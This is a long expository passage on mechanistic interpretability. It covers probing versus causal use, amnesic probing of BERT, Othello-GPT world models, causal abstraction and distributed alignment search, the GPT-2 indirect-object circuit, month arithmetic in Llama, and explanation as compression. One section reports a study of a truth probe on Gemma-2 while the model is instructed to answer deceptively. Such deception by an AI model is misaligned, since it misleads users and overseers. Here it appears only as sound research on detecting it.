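Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8% but remained above chance and nearly equal.

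They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half the strings, but it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Its accuracy was lower for networks with smaller internal vectors, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details.

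These experiments show that probe accuracy can be the same whether or not a property could help with the task. They don't show that the networks trained on ordinary pairs ignored tense. To show that, someone would have to remove tense from those networks' activations.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out this kind of removal on BERT, using an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection:

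1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, for instance part of speech, from the activation vectors.
2. Remove from every vector whatever lies along the classifier's weight directions. For a single direction w, the new vector is h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w. If h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 1), and the classifier's score is now zero for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It may find other directions that also predict the property.
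4. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Removing many directions would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

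| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
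| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase more accurately than the grammatical relation, yet removing the phrase-start information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

The result for part of speech is strong because the errors are the kind that losing this property should cause. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word and had BERT predict it from the context, as in training. Removing the 12-type part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Part of speech helps more in predicting determiners because there are few of them, whereas there are thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say"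 in place of "of". Harding's test for use requires this sort of damage.

Two of the other results are weaker. Removing the grammatical relation meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which destroys nearly everything, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. When the words being predicted were hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, which by the paper's own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the relation. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. In the table it could, so the task was largely to reproduce that word. With the words hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

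Harding points out that the algorithm removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a nonlinear probe can still recover the property, and that it may also disturb other properties that share directions with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving BERT the true labels back and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12-type part-of-speech labels but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so there the algorithm had removed more than intended.

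### Features a probe reads and features that move an answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that separates true from false statements using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They split that layer's activations into features using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 features.

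The probe's score for a vector h is w·h, where w is its weight vector. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ·(w·dᵢ)

so a feature with a large w·dᵢ can strongly affect the probe. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of this number. They also ranked them by how much a slight change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 of each ranking had only 22 features in common, though chance would give two or three.

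They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
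| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. This was despite being the larger disturbance, since it took away 13.9% of the vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

The paper's title suggests a sharper split than these numbers support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe had found something that affects behaviour. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe, once the selection took account of how active each feature was. Identifying the causes from the probe's weights alone did not work. The gap also narrowed on data that Tiwari and colleagues had kept out of the rankings. There, removing 28 features that were high in both rankings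 changed 12.2% of answers, while removing 28 that only the probe ranked highly changed 8.5%. The main evidence comes from one model, one layer and one dictionary.

### A board inside a network

The best-known case of a decoded property that passes a test of whether the model uses it comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of every disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

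In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move, using lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Its input never included the rules or the board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well after training on data without a quarter of the possible openings, so it had not simply memorised games.

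They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights. The random network's activations contain the board too, since the moves determine it, but training made the board much easier for a small probe to recover. Linear probes had error rates of about 20% at best, even on the trained network.

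To test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations, over several layers, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered board. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, since they never occur in play. The edits also make the activations misrepresent the game, and the network then predicts moves that fit the altered board.

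*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why linear probes had failed. The network represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, not by whether they are black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was about 99% accurate in the later layers, and adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as well as the earlier edits had. A probe for "black" must combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and, as with the two coin flips, no linear probe can compute this combination from its separate parts.

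These results show that the later layers use the board, but not how the network works it out from the moves. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a research post on the forum LessWrong, found many neurons that follow narrow rules about a few squares, whereas a person would keep a board in mind and apply one general rule about trapped lines. A typical narrow rule is that if a disc has just landed on a certain square and its neighbours in one direction are occupied, those neighbours now belong to the player who placed it. The post could not rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that such collections of narrow rules are common in deep learning. On this account, networks often model real regularities, but their variables don't match the natural ones, and their skills are spread over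 many parts that are each reliable only in some cases.

Either a general rule or a patchwork of local rules could produce the same decodable board, and the later layers could use it in the same way. The edits therefore don't show which one produced the board.

### An effect does not reveal a role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the gap between representing information and using it as one of several that researchers must cross to get from an observation to a mechanism. A probe can show that a network represents some information. Researchers need additional evidence for each further claim: that later computation uses the information, that a component plays a particular role, and that the roles depend on one another in a particular way. An intervention on a component that changes the output shows that the component is relevant,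 but several accounts of its role may predict the same change.

In the True/False experiment, for example, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". That is 12% of the model's 710 original "True" answers, compared with 4% of its "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features carry evidence that a statement is true. But a feature that merely favours the word "True" would produce the same pattern, and the model's answers became slightly less accurate after the removal. One could test the two accounts by having the model answer "A" for true and "B" for false, then swapping the letters. Removing the features should still affect the answers if they represent truth, but not if they only favour the word "True".

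The same ambiguity underlies a philosophical objection. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to cause sleep. Someone who says that a model called a review positive because its "positive sentiment direction" was active may be doing the same thing. If the direction got its name because activating it makes the model call reviews positive, the explanation names the cause by its effect. Intervening on the direction doesn't resolve this objection, because the direction was named for the result of that intervention. Similarly, showing that more opium makes people sleepier wouldn't explain why it does.

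Even the candidate's answer has a little content, because it places the cause in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations or the warm drink that came with it. Likewise, finding that one direction in a middle layer can change the verdict rules out many other possible locations for the cause. But it does not explain how the words of the review led to the verdict.

Despite this objection, the direction can still explain the verdict if researchers learn what activates it and what else it does. Suppose they found that certain attention heads activate the direction in response to words such as "delightful", and that a "not" before the word reverses the effect. Suppose they also found that the direction raises the model's estimate of how likely the reviewer is to return and makes its summary of the review warmer. They could then describe the direction without mentioning the verdict, and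 use that description to predict new cases, such as how the model will respond to "hardly delightful". Chemists did much the same for the dormitive virtue by isolating morphine and finding out how it acts on the nervous system and what else it does to the body.

Othello-GPT already meets much of this demand. The rules of the game define when a square holds one of the opponent's discs, independently of the network's output. Earlier moves determine which squares hold those discs, and a single disc can affect which moves are legal in several parts of the board. When Li and colleagues changed a disc, they could therefore predict a set of consequences and check them against the network.

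### Components that make up for one another

Sometimes an intervention has little effect even though the component matters. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but when a researcher removes it, a later component adds 2 more than usual. The score drops by only 1, so the head seems to contribute a third of what it really does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input. Harding also warns that back-up mechanisms can hide the effect of changing an early layer. As one remedy, Harding suggests looking at how the intervention changes each later layer's provisional prediction, instead of only the final output.

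Something similar may have happened in the BERT experiments. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they removed it from a higher layer, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. The removal left any nonlinear information in place, so the later layers may have turned it back into a linear form, or they may have worked out the part of speech again from the context. Either way, a small effect on the final prediction would not show that BERT did not use part of speech in the early layers.

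Removal can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, while destroying it caused only a temporary loss of song. The sudden silencing had apparently disrupted other circuits that could work without the region once they had time to recover.

If intervening on a property changes the model's behaviour in a specific, predicted way, that is good evidence that the model uses the property. Finding no change is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, unless the researcher has also checked whether other parts of the model compensated for the intervention.

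Compensation shows how the parts of a system depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues treat as a separate question from what each part does. Their example is a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a region in each half of the brain predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Each side could evidently maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side could have shown.

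Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on the local rules in Othello-GPT by ablating the neurons for several rules about one square, first separately and then together. If the rules are redundant with one another, each separate ablation should barely affect the decoded disc, while ablating them all should corrupt both the disc and the model's predictions for every move whose legality depends on it. If the network also computes the board by a general rule, the disc should still be decoded correctly after the joint ablation.

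## The view that an explanation states the algorithm the network runs

If an explanation states the algorithm the network runs, it has to identify the quantities the network computes on the way to its output and describe how it computes each one from the others. Othello-GPT, for example, might work out its board by a general rule or by many local ones. These possibilities differ only in the steps the network takes, so on this view an explanation has to specify which it uses.

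A common motivation for this view, according to Williams and colleagues, is that any task has many possible solutions, so a model's success doesn't reveal which one it uses. A puzzle that Geiger and colleagues take from animal psychology illustrates this. The animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. For example, two apples are like two pears, and an apple with a pear is like a plum with a fig, but two apples are not like a plum with a fig. Chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons so far have not.

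Suppose the four objects are numbers, each 0 or 1. Here are two algorithms for the puzzle:

- **Algorithm 1.** Set B₁ to 1 if the first two numbers match and to 0 if they don't. Set B₂ in the same way from the last two numbers. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.
- **Algorithm 2.** Set D₁ to 1 if the first two numbers match and to 0 if they don't, but never use it. Work out the answer from all four numbers at once, store it in D₂, and give D₂ as the answer.

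The two algorithms give the same answer on all 16 inputs, and a probe for "the first two numbers match" would also succeed on both. But replacing B₁ with its opposite always flips the answer of Algorithm 1, while replacing D₁ with its opposite never changes the answer of Algorithm 2. Neither result can be predicted from a table of inputs and outputs, because the table has no intermediate variable to replace. A claim about the algorithm can therefore be false even if it matches every output, which distinguishes it from a restatement.

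An algorithm can also help predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle for shapes and faces by Algorithm 1, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it for shapes and arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result in language models from a 2025 study by Huang and others. Locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict whether the model would still succeed on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

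### When a network implements an algorithm

A network contains far more detail than any algorithm a person would write down for it. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to define when the two still match. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can take this form.

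Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Two maps connect them. The map τ (tau) turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. To find out what an intervention does to the algorithm's variables, one can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with the translated intervention applied. The equation requires both methods to give the same values (in mathematical terms, the diagram commutes). Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation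 covers ordinary behaviour as well.

Interchange interventions are the most useful for this purpose. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its activations. They then run it on another input, the base, and overwrite the same part with the recorded values. The inserted values are therefore values the network produces itself, though perhaps never together with the other activations from the base run.

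Researchers usually define τ by assigning each of the algorithm's variables a separate set of activations and a rule for reading its value from them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that every τ defined this way can be built from three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

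Grouping alone is often not enough, because a network may spread one of the algorithm's variables over many activations that also carry other variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden layer stores the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = x₁·cos 20° + x₂·sin 20°
y₂ = −x₁·sin 20° + x₂·cos 20°

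The last step undoes the rotation and outputs 1 if the two numbers add up to 2. The input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) gives (0.94, −0.34). A researcher might want to move the value of x₁ from the second run into the first, which should make both inputs count as 1. Copying y₁ doesn't do this, because x₁ is spread across both activations. The copy gives (0.94, 0.94), which rotates back to two numbers that add up to 1.77, so the output stays at 0. If the researcher instead rotates both states back, replaces the first run's first number with the second run's, and rotates the result forward again, the hidden state becomes (1.28, 0.60) and the output is 1.

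Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an invertible change of coordinates, called a translation, before the grouping. Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of it can be grouped so that the equation holds. The choice of which translations to permit matters a great deal, because without limits almost any network implements almost any algorithm.

### A network small enough to check by hand

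Geiger and colleagues give a network for the puzzle about pairs. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Written out as equations, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
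k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99·k₃ − 0.99·k₄)

An output of 0 means yes, the pairs are alike, and anything above 0 means no.

Matching the network to Algorithm 1 involves grouping h₁ and h₂ as B₁, and h₃ and h₄ as B₂. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, which happens only when both are 0 and the first two inputs match. The same rule gives B₂. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, so the grouping leaves it out.

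One test uses (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base. In the source, the first pair differs and the second matches, while the reverse is true in the base. The test copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
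| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Algorithm 1 predicts this because the swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, which makes them equal and changes the answer to yes. Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer. It copied the value for one pair, which the rest of the network then compared with the value for the other.

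The last two weights have to be −0.99 for this to work. If they were +0.99, y would be 1.99 before the swap and 1.98 after it, and the answer would stay "no". The network would also get the ordinary input (0, 1, 1, 0) wrong.

These weights are useful for larger numbers, though the network would answer correctly on every input of 0s and 1s without them. With (0, 2, 0, 1), both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so k₁ is 1. The negative weights cancel this and bring y down to 0, the correct value. They stop working when one difference is more than 199 times the other. With (0, 200, 0, 1), y is 0.01 and the network wrongly outputs no. Algorithm 1 therefore describes this network exactly on inputs of 0s and 1s but incorrectly on some others, so any claim that a network runs an algorithm must state the range of inputs it covers.

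### Scoring an imperfect match

Nobody expects the equation to hold exactly in a large language model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes work on such models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it as

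IIA = E over i∼P of 1[ out(τ(Run(Lᵢ))) = out(Run(H_ω(i))) ]

where P is a probability distribution over interventions, "out" picks out the output variables, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the source and the base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary agreement with the algorithm. It is thus a stricter version of accuracy that also tests combinations which no single input would produce.

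An IIA score means little without a baseline, as in the case of the small network. There are 256 ways to choose a base and a source from its 16 inputs. If a researcher swaps h₁ and h₂ each time, the network gives the predicted answer in all 256 cases, so IIA is 100%. If the researcher wrongly assumes that h₁ alone stores B₁ and swaps only that, the network gives the predicted answer in 176 cases, or 69%. Swapping nothing would score 50%, since B₁ has the same value in the source and the base half the time, so 69% is less of a success than it may sound.

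### Distributed alignment search

In the small network it is easy to see which activations to swap. In a trained network, the researcher has to find them. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, does this by training. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe the procedure as they applied it to a language model:

1. Write down an algorithm and choose one of its variables, V. Choose a place to look for it, such as the residual stream at the last token after a certain layer, and a number of dimensions, k.
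2. Pick two prompts, an original and a counterfactual. (These are the base and the source.) Run the algorithm on the counterfactual, note the value of V, and insert that value into a run of the algorithm on the original. The result is the target output.
3. Run the network on both prompts and record the vectors at the chosen place, h_o for the original and h_c for the counterfactual.
4. Replace h_o with h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o) and run the remaining layers. R is a matrix with k columns, which are perpendicular and of length 1. The formula overwrites the part of the vector that lies along those k directions and leaves everything else unchanged.
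5. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay frozen.
6. Repeat with many pairs of prompts, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the network with the rotated inputs, the right R for x₁ is the single column (0.94, −0.34). Putting it into the formula turns (0.34, 0.94) into (1.28, 0.60), the same hidden state as before.

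Geiger and colleagues studied networks that had learned the puzzle about pairs from examples. They could not match Algorithm 1 to any sets of hidden units until they rotated the hidden layer. This is fairly strong evidence that the networks evaluate each pair separately, because a rotation is a very limited way of translating between the network and the algorithm.

The search resembles training a probe, except that R has to make the rest of the network produce the right output, so the search can't succeed by finding information that the later layers ignore. It can still overfit by finding directions that work only for the kind of prompt it was trained on.

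It can also miss a variable that the network stores in a form no rotation could isolate. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's order of magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so neither has its own direction to swap. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

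### Circuits

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Researchers who study circuits usually work the other way, finding the components that matter and then trying to say what each one does. Barez and colleagues compare this with research from the 1990s that extracted finite state automata, a simple kind of program, from recurrent networks.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), which studied the language model GPT-2 small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues proposed that it does this in three steps: it finds the names in the sentence, discards the name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

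| Kind of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use the copied information to mark the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the mark to the last position, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
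| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do much of the name movers' work if those are ablated |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated for the loss.

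"Interpretability in the Wild" tests its circuit in three ways. Let F be the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated name, averaged over many sentences. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, which is run by ablating every head outside it.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F measures the preference in the model M and in the circuit C. F was 3.56 for the model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the preference.

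**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where ∖K means "with K ablated". The circuit and the model should therefore perform about equally well after the same heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit. But when they ablated the name movers, the smaller circuit failed at the task while the whole model could still do it. The full circuit did much better in tests of this kind, though a search for the worst possible K still found large differences between it and the model.

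**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each v, there must be a set K such that F(C∖K) changes considerably when v is also ablated. The definition includes K because some heads, such as the backup name movers, do little until other heads are ablated.

The 87% figure depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. Others replace the output with zeros, or with the head's output on another prompt. If a head outside the circuit sends the same signal on every prompt, and the name movers need that signal to work, the circuit passes the test when the head's output is replaced with the average, which preserves the signal, but fails when it is replaced with zeros, which remove it.

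In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested published circuits, including this one, and varied how they ablated the rest of the model. The scores changed with the replacement value and with whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that even which circuit is best for a task depends on the kind of ablation. It would be more accurate to say that this circuit is 87% faithful under one particular kind of ablation.

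Even a circuit with perfect scores would not yet be an algorithm, because it shows where the important computation happens but not what information the heads pass to one another. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, might send "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name that came second". On the sentence about Mary and John, both messages lead to the same answer, and both are compatible with the same 26 heads. An interchange intervention can separate them by using a source sentence with different names in the same order. The message about position will still fit the base sentence, but the message about the name won't. Wang and colleagues separated the two and found that the heads send both, and that position has the larger effect. The three circuit tests could not have revealed this, since they only measure what happens when heads are missing.

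### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues combined both approaches in their 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the answer was no more than one full cycle away, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

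Earlier research found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, and that small transformers trained only on clock-style arithmetic also compute with circles. This suggests that the model finds the month six months after August by moving six steps around the circle to February. It could instead add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February. Both methods give the same answers, so a complete list of the model's answers would not show which one it uses.

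Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues looked for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. For example, they moved the starting month from a prompt about October into a prompt that asked for two months after April, and checked whether the model now answered "December". Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 95% for both the starting month and the number to add. Just after that block, IIA dropped by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached about 100% for the resulting month, so the block evidently combines the two inputs. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition such as "6+8=", though they ran the search separately for each task.

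Probes found a circle of months at the token that names the month. The circle account also requires one at the last token when the model combines its inputs, but probes could not reliably find one there until layers 22 to 25, well after that step.

The most informative experiment moved activations from month prompts into addition prompts. "One month after August" and "thirteen months after August" both lead to September, but the sums are 9 and 21, counting August as 8. After the swap, the model tended to output 9 in the first case and 21 in the second. If it had already reduced the result to a month by layer 18, both swaps should have had the same effect. Over 60% of the swaps produced the predicted sum, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, and none produced a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that month problems never require the model to represent the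 hundreds digit, so the swap leaves it undetermined.

Swaps in the other direction worked too. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". The success rate was at least 40% for each of the three cycles, compared with 4% to 14% for random guessing. For months, it was about as high as the model's normal accuracy. These rates are well below 100%, so the addition algorithm is only an approximate account of the model, but the circle account doesn't predict such results at all.

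The addition algorithm also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a month wrong, as it did when asked which month is twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues moved its layer-18 result into an addition prompt. In 63% of these interventions, the model output the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30 in the October example). So in many cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. A description of only the model's inputs and outputs would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

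They then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They picked 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18's feed-forward block, by how strongly each one writes to the directions that store the sum. Ablating these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%.

The neurons fall into groups that each track the sum in a different cycle, of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the group with a cycle of 2 represents "even", and the groups with cycles of 5 and 10 both represent a remainder of 2. The groups with longer cycles narrow down which number ending in 2 it is. In the group with a cycle of 2, one neuron fires when the sum is odd and another when both numbers being added are even. Ablating only these two neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours,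 as one would expect if the model had lost the information about whether the sum was even or odd. No group has a cycle of 7, 12 or 24, although those are the natural cycles for weekdays, months and hours.

To test the dials directly, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them on addition prompts alone, then used the probes to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, in "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn "July" into "June". These changes generally moved the model's predictions to the intended answer. However, the researchers had to amplify the dials' signal to ten times its normal strength, so the model probably also relies on something the probes did not capture.

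This account is much closer to an algorithm than a list of 28 neurons would be, because it describes what each group computes and how the groups together determine the sum. It covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. It also leaves out how the later layers turn 14 into "February", the step where the model often goes wrong.

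## The view that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains

A complete copy of Llama-3.1-8B would do better than the addition account on every test that Feucht and colleagues ran. It gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes, and responds to every interchange intervention in the same way. It also meets the definition of causal abstraction, since a network is trivially an abstraction of itself. But someone who receives eight billion numbers and instructions for multiplying them hasn't learned how the model finds the month six months after August. A table of the model's answers is correct for every question it lists, but it is just as uninformative, since no one can use it to predict the answer to any other question.

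On the view that explanation is a kind of compression, an explanation must account for something in fewer bits than it takes to write that thing out in full. A copy of a network and a table of its behaviour are each as long as what they describe, so by this standard neither explains anything.

### Understanding as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea from the philosophy of science to neural networks. On this account, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour could fill many pages, but an equation and the starting conditions can generate all of it. A record of coin flips has no shorter description, so it contains nothing to understand. Ayonrinde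 and Jaburi expect trained networks to be at least partly compressible, like the pendulum record, because a network can only generalise to new inputs by picking up regularities in its training data.

Explanations are the compressions that help someone understand. Compression alone isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. Which compressions help depends on the concepts the person already has and on what they want to do.

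They also define what makes an explanation mechanistic. It must concern the network itself, not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace the causes of the output step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. The aim is what they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness, which the GPT-2 circuit's 87% score measures, requires only the same outputs.

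A full record of the network's computation on an input meets all these conditions. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is valid but not good. To say what it lacks, they collect a list of explanatory virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science:

| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
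|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives a high probability to the observations it was built on |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule out a great deal |
| Prior plausibility | Fits what people already know |
| Unification and co-explanation | Connects observations instead of treating each one separately |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, few bits or a short program |
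| Fruitfulness | Predicts observations that nobody had when they devised it |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail |
| Being hard to vary | Can't absorb a small change without getting worse |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. They illustrate the last with David Deutsch's example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another goddess, or grief with anger, and the myth would predict the same winters. But the modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change its predictions, including the prediction that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

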